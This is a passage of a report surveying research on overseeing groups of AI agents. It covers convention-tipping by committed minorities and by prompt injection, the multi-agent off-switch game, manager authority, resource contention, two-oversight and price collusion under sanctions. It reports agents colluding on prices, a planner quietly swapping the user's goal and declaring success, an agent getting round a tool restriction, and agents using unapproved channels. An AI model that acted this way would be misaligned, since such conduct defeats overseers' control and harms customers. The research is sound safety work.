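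De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a majority against the agents' own bias could last for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. To check the method, they started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly separated the pairs where groups recovered from those where they stayed stuck. Gemma groups always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever their starting point. The researchers call a stuck group "misaligned", but this means only that it holds a view it would not have reached if it had started evenly split. People disagree about which view is right on many of the pairs.

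An overseer can therefore predict how a large group will behave only if they know its starting state. For example, new software agents will inherit a codebase that reflects their predecessors' habits, and may keep those habits even if they would have chosen better ones from scratch.

An overseer might try to protect a minority view by assigning it to an agent, for example by making one the sceptic. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) found in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* that whether an agent keeps its assigned view depends on the model. They gave ten agents opposing positions on subsidies for electric cars, let them exchange statements for 20 rounds, and measured their opinions with a questionnaire after each round.

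When agents held firm positions but heard from no other agents, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested this way. When the agents could discuss, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash groups stayed in two separate camps. GPT-5.6 Sol groups moved much closer together, and only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents finished on their starting side.

The runs without discussion matter because repeated questioning can also change an agent's answers. With a less committed set of positions, Claude Opus 5 agents converged at least as much without discussion as with it, so a researcher who saw only the discussions would have wrongly blamed peer pressure. The experiments covered only two economic policies, with three to five runs per condition, and they can't show whether giving way was a mistake, since a sceptic who hears a good argument should change its mind. But an overseer can't assume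 that the word "sceptic" in an agent's instructions will keep an independent view in the group.

### Adding members that never change their minds

The overseer can also steer a group towards a convention by choosing its members. At Hawthorne, a fast worker who joined the relay assemblers urged the others on and helped raise the group's output. Ashery and colleagues tried something similar in the naming game, starting with groups of 24 or 48 agents that remembered only one convention and then adding agents that always used the alternative.

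When there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else adopted their convention. With fewer, the group remained mixed. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which convention was already in place. Conventions that the model's agents tended to favour took more committed agents to overturn. In Llama 3.1 70B groups, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people had put the tipping point at about 25%.

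An overseer could use this to establish a convention, such as a standard way of reporting faults, by including a few agents with firm instructions to use it. The group will probably keep the convention if the model already favours it.

An intruder can do the same thing, because the other agents respond to what the committed ones keep doing, whoever put them there. The intruder may not need to add an agent. Text that an existing agent reads, such as a bug report from outside the company, can contain hidden instructions that the agent then follows. This is called prompt injection, and Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use it to introduce a norm. A single compromised agent may be enough to overturn a convention if one agent was enough to establish it.

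An intruder may also be able to change a group's opinion and leave before anyone notices. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a Gemma group of 50 that was discussing whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex. The group's opinion changed and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. When the subject was renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. They warn about small numbers of adversarial agents, but most companies would notice 35 newcomers joining a group of 50, so the single agent in 48 is more worrying.

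Little was at stake in either experiment, because the letters were arbitrary. An agent that would copy a colleague's letter might still refuse to join a colleague in leaking customers' addresses, so the percentages don't show how many intruders it would take to spread serious misconduct. For a convention that matters, the overseer can run the same test in a copy of the real group, adding committed opponents until the group abandons the convention.

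### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An overseer choosing members will want agents that are corrigible, meaning that they let people overrule them or switch them off. But Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

They start from an existing model of one agent and one person who want the same result. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. It is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. The person knows but sometimes chooses wrongly, so waiting lets the agent benefit from the person's knowledge but exposes it to the person's mistakes. The agent prefers to wait when it is unsure enough of the action's value and confident enough in the person. Specifically, if its estimate of the action's value has mean μ and standard deviation σ,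 it prefers to wait as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the person is.

In the main example, one agent controls an advertising campaign for shoes and another controls one for coats. A marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% for shoes and 60% for coats, and the company earns 40% of what the shoe campaign would have earned alone plus 60% of what the coat campaign would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent defers to the manager when its expected value is at most 0.5, so either agent would defer if the other were switched off.

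With both agents switched on, their expected results are as follows, with the shoe agent's first in each pair.

| | Coat agent launches | Coat agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoe agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Shoe agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both are waiting, the shoe agent can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. The coat agent can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both have launched, neither gains by going back to waiting. Each would have deferred to the manager about its own campaign, but waiting also leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

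The proof assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't talk to each other, and each know what the other believes. The example also depends on the shared budget. If the company's earnings were the sum of what each campaign would earn alone, the other campaign would add the same amount whatever an agent did, and two agents that deferred alone would also defer together. The software agents' work often doesn't add up like this, because two changes to the same program can interfere with each other.

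The differences in the table are small, and both agents start close to the point where each would stop deferring even on its own. Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure also appears with many other ways of combining the two results. However, their agents are mathematical ideals, and nobody has shown that groups of language models make this calculation.

An earlier version of the paper describes a simpler case in which two countries' cyber-defence systems face the same emergency. Each system does best to wait for human approval if the other waits, and to act without it if the other acts. Agrawal and colleagues point out that both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. An overseer who has tested each system alone will have seen it only wait for approval.

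Choosing more obedient agents may not solve this, since the agents in both examples already pass the individual test. The overseer has to test whether they still wait when they have reason to think others won't. Preventing them from acting without approval would be more reliable, but that changes their permissions rather than the group's membership.

### Deciding on the mix and the size

Mixing models helps most when there is a way to identify the right answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a diverse team did far better than a team of copies when a good judge picked the best answer, but no better when the team took a majority vote. This would explain why a vote on Colombian law did so badly even though at least one model nearly always had the right answer. For the software agents, a test can pick out the one fix in five that works, so the head of engineering should benefit from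 asking different models for fixes. A mixture offers less when the question is whether code will be easy to change in three years, because no test can check that.

Some evidence supports voting among a mixture of models. On a set of formal logic problems, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a mixture beat the same number of agents using the best single model, and that adding more copies soon brought little benefit. If an overseer uses a vote, the largest model family shouldn't win simply because it has the most copies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, which works as long as every family is right more often than wrong.

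Mixing models can also weaken coordination. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six teams, each with three different models acting as warrior, forager and miner. Compared with teams made up of copies of one of these models, the mixed teams scored 3.3 points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on the basic tasks. A mixture therefore suits work that agents can do separately, such as checking releases, better than work in which they have to anticipate one another.

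Limiting the size of groups can expose arbitrary choices. On the figures used earlier for tabs and spaces, a group of ten would settle on tabs about 60% of the time. Ten such groups working separately would probably disagree, which would show the overseer that the agents had no strong reason for either choice. One group of 100 would nearly always choose tabs, so it would appear to have a reason. With ten groups, though, someone has to reconcile ten sets of habits. Smaller groups also won't remove shared errors, because ten groups of ten copies have the same blind spots as one group of 100.

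Nobody yet knows how far these findings apply to mixed groups, because in the experiments on naming, conformity and assigned opinions, every group consisted of copies of a single model. Mixing models might stop a group from settling too quickly on a shared bias, but it might also let the model that gives way least decide the outcome. If GPT-4.1 agents hold their positions and Claude Opus 5 agents tend to abandon theirs, a few GPT-4.1 agents in a Claude group could act as a committed minority without the overseer intending it. Replacing one model with a newer version could also change which members give way, so an overseer would need to repeat the group's tests after each replacement.

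## Arranging authority, communication and shared resources

After choosing the agents, an overseer has to decide how they can affect one another. For the 100 software agents, this means deciding which can send back others' work, which can read customers' messages, and how they share the machines that run the tests. Researchers have compared many such arrangements, but mostly by the quality of the work. These comparisons are only a partial guide, because good work can still leave out something the overseer cared about.

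### A manager that can send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, compared teams that differed only in the manager's authority. In each team, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic took turns working on a business report about a gaming laptop, and a fifth agent, the manager, passed the work along. The manager could only comment in flat teams, but in hierarchical teams it could order any of the others to redo their work, up to twice per report. Each kind of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

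A panel of five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful, giving them an average of 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62 for the hierarchical teams' reports. The flat teams' reports also scored higher for clarity, though that result depended on which judges the researchers included. The hierarchical teams took a third longer and processed one and a half times as much text.

The difference arose during revision. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were not longer or more hedged than the flat teams' reports. When the manager asked for a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and softened its claims. The finished hierarchical reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the reports were at least as good as the flat teams' reports.

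Hedging is appropriate when a claim is uncertain, and we can't tell caution from evasion by counting words. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports chose the flat one in 21 of 39 decisions and often disagreed. The evidence that revision softened the reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to demand revisions only when it can verify something. Their experiment couldn't test this, because there were almost no verifiable errors for a manager to fix. The laptops' specifications were the only part of the reports that anyone could verify, and they were right in 85 of the 86 reports.

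*TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a system for long software projects, gives this advice some support. One permanent manager agent plans the work, another gets it done, and a third checks it and can reject it. Each manager hires its own workers. On a project to build a typesetting program, the checker rejected 18.6% of the work it examined, mostly because a change had made the program's output worse. It rejected nothing on two projects with exact automatic tests.

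On five hard programming problems, the system scored an average of 53.2 out of 80, compared with 43.6 for a single agent using the same model. But the single agent scored higher on the problem with the most compact solution, 80 to 62.9. Each result comes from a single run, and the two set-ups differed in much more than the checker. For now, it seems reasonable for the head of engineering to let a manager agent send back code that fails a test, but not code that it only judges could be better.

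### How much freedom to leave

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of dividing work. Eight agents using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, now old model, worked on complex business tasks, and an AI judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How the agents divided the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent gave the others their roles, and they worked at the same time | 0.640 |
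| Sequential | Agents worked in a fixed order, saw what earlier agents had finished, and chose their own roles or sat out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announced the roles they intended to take, then made their final choices | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents all chose at once, knowing only which roles agents had taken in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Agents scored worst with near-total autonomy (Shared) and best with autonomy within a fixed order (Sequential). With 16 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order also outscored the coordinator, 0.875 to 0.767.

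Dochkina concludes that agents need a little structure and a lot of freedom. But the arrangements also gave the agents different information. Only agents working in a fixed order could see what others had already finished on the current task. The fully autonomous agents couldn't see this, so they duplicated one another's roles. The results may therefore reflect the benefit of seeing other agents' work more than the benefit of limiting freedom. A fixed order is also slow. If 100 agents take turns of five minutes each, the last one finishes after more than eight hours.

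The benefit of letting agents choose their own roles also depended on the model. In another of Dochkina's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did 3.5% better with self-chosen roles than with fixed ones, while GLM-5 agents did 9.6% worse. An overseer who switches to a cheaper model may have to go back to assigning roles. The tasks were synthetic and no person checked the judge's scores, so the exact percentages matter less than the opposite effects on the two models.

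Anthropic found that structure made much less difference when groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams and work together. For others, it specified the teams, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. In a third version, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. All three versions produced bad games that had confusing interfaces and didn't run at a playable speed.

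The choice of model mattered more. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

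The chief executive probably made so little difference partly because its authority existed only in the agents' instructions. In the other two experiments, software controlled when each agent worked and what it saw. The games were also so poor that a modest benefit from better organisation would have been hard to see.

### Good work and faithful work

These experiments show which structures produce better work. Shen and colleagues' ethics scores and Xu and colleagues' counts of reserved actions come closer to measuring whether a group does what its overseer wants. The ethics scores, however, use the developer's principles as a stand-in for the overseer's wishes.

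| Experiment | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agachan and colleagues | Whether the manager could order revisions | Quality | Slightly better without that power |
| Dochkina | Who assigned roles, and what agents saw | Quality | Best with a fixed order and free choice of role |
| Anthropic's game | Roles and a chief executive, in the prompt | Quality and coordination | Little difference |
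| Shen and colleagues | Shape and size of 90 consultancies | Business value and adherence to principles | Little difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Levels of supervising agents | Use of reserved actions | More violations in deeper teams |

In the consultancies, hierarchies slightly lowered both the ethics and business scores. Agents' instructions had a clearer effect than the organisation's structure. When more members had prompts telling them to ignore ethics, the ethics score was lower and the business score was higher.

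The typesetting project shows how a group can do careful work towards a goal that its overseer didn't set. The user had asked for a program that produced "binary identical" PDF files, meaning files that matched a reference exactly. The planning agent decided this was impossible and instead judged the work by how similar the pages looked to those of an existing program. It eventually declared the project complete at an average similarity of 99.21%.

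A good engineer might have made the same substitution, but would have told the client. The researchers had deliberately left the agents without human guidance, so no person could object. The checking agent couldn't reveal the change because it was judging the work by the new standard. An overseer who relies on a checker should therefore give the checker the original goal and stop the planner from editing that goal.

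### Facts that only one agent knows

Suppose four agents are deciding whether to move the company's records to a new database. All four know the same three advantages of moving, and each also knows one drawback that the others don't. If every point carries the same weight, each agent sees more reasons to move than to stay, even though the group as a whole knows four drawbacks and only three advantages.

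Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have used such tasks since the 1980s to study how groups pool information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of these studies, which found that groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member knew. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

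Anthropic gave similar problems to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

The problems were therefore easy, and the groups went wrong in the discussion. Most groups would have done better by choosing at random, because the facts that all their agents knew pointed to the wrong option. Some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others mentioned it but didn't argue for it once the group seemed to agree.

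If the facts are few enough for one agent to read, and it has permission to see them all, the overseer can let that agent decide. Otherwise, each agent could list everything it knows before any of them states a preference. This should help when agents forget to mention facts, but less when the others hear the facts and dismiss them.

Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously would make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. It is safer to require the dissenter to supply evidence the others can check, such as the log entry that shows the fault.

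Communication helps most when agents can use one another's discoveries but don't depend on them. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search 15 open-source projects for security holes. The agents built tools, specialised in different kinds of fault, and found 266 holes. Agents working separately, each with an assigned place to search, found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and found roughly half its holes outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of holes for the same effort. But they had only 12 holes in common, so using both is worthwhile.

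Sometimes an overseer should restrict communication. Lyu and colleagues let a manager agent decide whether a worker sees all of a project's discussions, a selection, or none. Showing none is useful when the worker is checking code independently, because a worker that has read why its colleagues think the code is correct may search less carefully for mistakes. But an overseer can't assume agents will use only the channels provided, since some of OpenAI's agents communicated in ways nobody had approved.

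### Sharing a limited resource

In the job-queue run described earlier, the agents made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. They had no other way to coordinate. If a free place goes to whichever agent asks next, an agent can improve its chances by asking more often, and the others must do the same to keep up. They all end up asking constantly, and none has an advantage.

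If the 100 software agents each asked 30 times a second, they would send 10.8 million requests an hour. Limiting each agent to one request a minute would cut this to 6,000. That might free some capacity, if answering requests uses any, but it would not create more places or determine whose job should run first.

A numbered queue would remove the reason for asking repeatedly. Each agent would submit a job once, keep its place, and receive a message when its turn came. An agent could still gain by submitting 500 jobs, so the system would also need a quota, such as three waiting jobs per agent. If agents can start other agents, each agent has to share one quota with all its descendants, or it could get around the limit by starting more agents.

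If jobs run in strict order, an urgent security repair would wait behind routine tests. The overseer could let urgent jobs go first, but should decide what counts as urgent, because the agents have an incentive to call everything urgent.

Prices are an alternative to quotas. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study agents under the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent bids for a share of a resource and the price per unit is the total bid divided by the capacity. If the software agents bid 50 credits in total for 100 hours of testing, an hour costs half a credit. If they bid 200, it costs two credits, and an agent with little need for testing has a reason to wait. This works only if agents have a limited budget and a reason to save it, because an agent told only to finish today's job will spend everything it has.

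Anthropic suggests another remedy, a forum where agents can agree on good practice, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. Sometimes the easiest solution is to buy more capacity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), overload nearly disappeared when the resource was plentiful, though the experiment used tiny and very old models.

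### When overuse reduces what is left

The job queue has the same capacity every hour, no matter how heavily the agents used it the hour before. Other resources shrink with overuse. For example, an outside service might block the company for a day after too many requests.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a resource of this kind. Four copies of a model each managed one household's electricity and could draw on a shared reserve at night. Each had instructions to keep its own supply running. They couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. The reserve refilled fastest at a medium level and more slowly as it emptied.

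All three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok-4.3) preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the households needed, but overdrew it when the households needed more. In the scarcest condition, early requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's maximum refill rate, and by rounds five to seven the reserve had fallen below its most productive level. The agents then had less electricity for themselves.

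The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even four entirely selfish households would have preserved the reserve if they had valued their own later supply enough. They say the agents behaved like impatient optimisers. The agents ran on small models, and larger ones might plan further ahead.

With a quota, agents might not need to plan how much of a shared resource to take. Suppose a reserve holds 100 units when full and refills by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) units each round, where S is the amount left. It refills fastest at 50 units, when it gains 10 a round, so four agents could each take 2.5 units a round indefinitely.

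At 40 units, however, the reserve gains only 9.6, so the same quota would slowly empty it. A fixed quota could therefore fail after a single bad week. Someone has to measure the reserve, and the overseer has to lower the quota whenever the level falls below 50.

### Dividing control so that either agent can prevent harm

The overseer can also divide the power to cause damage. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, look for ways to divide it so that one faulty agent can't cause a given harm on its own. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, it could have guaranteed safety whatever the others did. Under two-oversight, every harmful outcome has at least two responsible agents.

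Their smallest example of two-oversight has six factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of two lakes.

| Factories | Possible lakes | Agent that chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A or B, B or C, A or C respectively | Pink, which goes first |
| 4, 5, 6 | A or B, B or C, A or C respectively | Purple, which goes second |

Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four put a load in it. Pink can put one load in each lake. At most two of Purple's factories can reach any one lake, so no lake can then receive more than three loads. Purple can also protect the fish by putting one load in each lake, whatever Pink has done, so the fish die only if both agents fail to do this.

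Dividing control among more agents doesn't always make harm less likely. Suppose there are only the first three factories, two loads kill a lake's fish, and three separate agents choose in turn. If the first uses lake A and the second uses lake C, the third has to add a second load to one of them. Neither of the first two could have guaranteed safety alone, so nobody is responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense. Giving the second and third factories to one agent solves the problem, because that agent can always put their loads in the two unused lakes.

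Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control makes at least *k* agents responsible for every harm, then a division among exactly *k* agents can too. They also give an efficient method for finding one.

Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, but not against two that cooperate. Protection against *k* colluding agents requires at least *k* + 1 responsible agents for every harm, so the overseer has to guess in advance how many might collude.

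Agents can also fail together without colluding. If Pink and Purple are copies of one model, they may miss the same dangerous situations, and the second agent then adds little protection.

For the software agents, a simple version would require two agents to approve each release, so that either could stop a bad one. Security specialists call the general principle separation of duty. But an agent that can stop a release might not use that power. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

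The method also requires someone to define the harm in advance, and assumes that agents act in turn and see what has happened so far. In the earlier example, three reasonable changes to log files combined to expose customers' addresses. Requiring two agents to approve each change would not have prevented this unless they knew about the other changes and what to look for. The definition also counts only harm, so two agents that blocked every release would fully satisfy it.

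### Conditions in the prompt and conditions in the software

The head of engineering could write "two agents must approve every release" in the agents' instructions, or set the release system to refuse any change that lacks two approvals. An agent can ignore or misread an instruction, or never receive it. The release system will still block the release, as long as no agent can alter its settings or release code some other way.

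Agachan and colleagues' experiment included both kinds of condition. Writers in the hierarchical teams had instructions to revise their drafts but faced no penalty for disobeying. One returned its draft unchanged, while the others made at least some changes. The software enforced a limit of two revisions, and in three runs it blocked a manager's request for a third.

Conditions set in a prompt can work well, and some can't be set any other way. Software can keep an agent out of the customer database, but it can't make the agent write code that will be easy to change in three years. The conditions most worth building into software are those that prevent serious harm and that a program can apply without judgement. A sanction can strengthen a written rule that software can't enforce, and researchers have compared written rules and sanctions in simulated markets.

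The three copies that fought over a program's language could lock one another out because they had root access, which gives complete control of a machine. One Mythos Preview agent noted in its reasoning that root access would let it revoke the others' access. Narrower permissions would have prevented lockouts, but the copies could still have kept replacing one another's versions of the program.

A restriction built into software can also be weaker than it looks. Lyu and colleagues' system enforces a daily spending limit by pausing the project when the money runs out. The tool that workers use to look up discussions controls which ones they can read. When this tool was missing at the start of one project, the planning agent read the underlying database directly. This workaround was harmless, and nobody had tried to hide anything from that agent. But a worker with the same access could read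 discussions that its manager had hidden. To prevent this, the restriction would have to apply to the database as well as the tool.

Tight restrictions can also block necessary work, as the permission lists did in the office tasks. An overseer tired of such interruptions may give the agents full access and risk another accident like the deleted home directory. It is better to find out which permissions a job needs, by running it in a copy of the system and recording what it uses.

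An overseer can enforce permissions only on systems it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish between groups run by one organisation, groups spanning several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can stop its own agents from sending customers' data to an outside analytics service. But it can't set permissions for the service's agents, so if it does share the data, it has to rely on a contract and some way of detecting breaches.

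## Rules, incentives and sanctions

Permissions can't prevent harm that results from individually legitimate actions. A pricing agent has to be able to set prices, and no single price shows whether it is competing with other sellers' agents or cooperating with them. Agents told only to maximise profit may keep prices high through tacit collusion, which is coordination against others' interests without any explicit agreement. To prevent this, an overseer has to change what the agents gain from it.

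### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose three sellers offer the same product at the same cost. Customers buy from the cheapest, or divide equally if the prices match. If all three charge the same high price, they each earn 40 per round, or 120 in total. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes all the customers and earns almost 120. But the others can respond by selling at cost from the next round on, and then nobody earns anything.

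Whether undercutting pays depends on the weight, w, that a seller puts on profit one round later. If w is 0.9, for example, earning 40 in the next round is worth 36 now. Earning 40 in every round is worth:

40 + 40w + 40w² + … = 40 / (1 − w)

This comes to at least 120 if w is two-thirds or more, and the seller then does better by keeping its price high. In general, if n equal sellers share a total profit of M, each compares (M/n) / (1 − w) with M. High prices can therefore last if:

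w ≥ 1 − 1/n

With eight sellers, each earns only 15 a round, and the required weight rises to seven-eighths. If w is 0.8, keeping prices high is worth 200 to each of three sellers, more than the 120 from undercutting, but only 75 to each of eight sellers, so the eight would undercut.

The weight reflects a seller's patience, the chance that the market will continue, and how often prices change. For example, a seller that values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, and resets its price daily, has a daily weight of about 99.97%, which satisfies the condition even with 3,000 sellers. Agents can reprice much more often than once a day, so adding sellers may do little to remove the incentive, although a larger group may find it harder to settle on a common price.

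The condition shows only that high prices can last, and selling at cost in every round is just as stable. The argument also assumes that sellers can see one another's prices and don't know which round will be the last. If they knew which round was last, each would undercut the others in that round, when nobody could retaliate. Expecting this, each would also undercut in the round before, and so on back to the first.

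Simple learning programs can already keep prices up in this way. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites simulated markets in which such programs charged high prices and punished undercutting. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms.

Patience affects agents built on language models much as the theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), impatient agents priced competitively. Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive benchmark, three charged 36% more, four 11% more, and five 3% more. The condition doesn't explain why three agents charged more than two did, because it concerns whether a high price can last, not how high it will be.

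Such prices are unlikely to result from incompetence. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found average prices 12% to 32% above the benchmark among agents that chose how much to produce, yet these agents picked the most profitable level of investment in 99.8% of their decisions. They used GPT-4, now an old model, but the main results of an experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also held for newer models.

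That experiment compared two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Agents whose prompt stressed long-run profit charged much more than agents whose prompt reminded them that lower prices can increase sales. The first group already knew this, so the reminder probably changed what the agents focused on. Even with the reminder, prices stayed above the competitive level. An overseer can therefore reduce the problem by rewording the goal but shouldn't expect to remove it.

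### Removing the channel but not the incentive

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a price-setting market, where all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. They began colluding almost as soon as they had a private channel. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who sold what. By the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

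When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using the public board that listed them.

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other. A private channel makes it easier to choose a price, but a public price list is enough for sellers to copy a price, notice who has undercut it and retaliate. They could still do all of this after the channel was removed, and they kept their profit. But the overseer lost the clearest evidence of collusion, which was messages agreeing on a minimum price. Matching prices are weaker evidence because they may be an ordinary response to the market. Closing the channel could therefore make collusion harder to detect without making it less common.

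Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers that compete hard will also end up at the same price, just above cost. Anthropic doesn't report price levels, so it is unclear whether customers paid less once the channel was gone. Agents also don't always manage to cooperate when it would benefit them. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents that could communicate played a repeated game in which each could gain by betraying the others, but all would do better if they cooperated. They all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, losing much of their reward.

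The 100 software agents don't set prices, but they could collude in a similar way. Suppose two agents approve each other's releases, and the overseer judges each by how many changes it releases. An agent that rejects the other's release can expect stricter review of its own next release. Both may then approve everything without either suggesting it.

*Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitors cannot detect collusion among pricing agents by reading their reasoning. An agent could truthfully reason that matching its rivals' prices is most profitable, without ever thinking of it as collusion.

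### A written prohibition compared with enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared telling agents not to collude with punishing them when they did. In each simulated market, two firms made the same two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that was cheaper for one firm to make was more expensive for its rival. In every round, the agent running each firm decided how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The more of a product the firms made, the lower its price. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes for themselves.

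Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each making only its cheaper product. Based on figures from the earlier experiment that the study set out to replicate, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about 1,444 a round. If they divided the market, each could earn 1,800, and customers would pay 70 a unit instead of about 63.

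Some specialisation is normal even under competition, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how much more each firm specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than competition would produce. They combined these measures into a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A firm that made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other would put its market well into the severe range.

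The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, each agent's prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor the agent's decisions. The third had public rules, a program that looked for violations, and sanctions.

The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old. Both firms used the same model in three of the six pairings and different models in the other three. Each pairing ran 15 times under each regime, giving 90 runs per regime.

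| | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Dominance of one firm, above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation of the more specialised firm, above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

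Cohen's d, a standard measure of such differences, divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation between runs. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. For the collusion score, d was 1.28 between sanctions and no governance, and 1.21 between sanctions and the written prohibition. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings.

The written prohibition lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. An overseer who had tested only Grok-4 Fast might have concluded that a written rule was reliable.

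Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A greater difference between sellers may reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language-model agents never sustained high prices against an older kind of program that learns by trial and error, even over 1,000 rounds.

### How the rules detected and punished collusion

The rules took the form of a graph, which listed the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. The main states were active, warned, fined and suspended. The system published the graph before the first round and couldn't make any move that the graph didn't contain. Enforcement then worked as follows:

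1. A monitoring program, which used no language model, read the public record of what the firms had made. It looked for four signs: firms changing output sharply in the same direction, firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
2. If the signs passed fixed thresholds, the program opened a case that cited the rule and the evidence.
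3. Using the case and the firm's current state, a set of published instructions selected the next move, such as from warned to fined.
4. An enforcement program checked that the graph allowed the move and that any waiting period had passed, and then carried it out.
5. The system recorded the move in a permanent log and told both firms about it in their next prompts.

A warning carried no fine. The first level of fine took 35% of a firm's profit for the round, the second took 75% and the third took all of it, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm had to stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings expired, and two rounds without signs of collusion earned a firm a credit that lowered its fine by one level. Apart from suspensions, the system never changed what an agent had decided to produce.

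The threat of punishment was rarely enough, and the system had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough. Despite these sanctions, every run showed at least mild signs of collusion.

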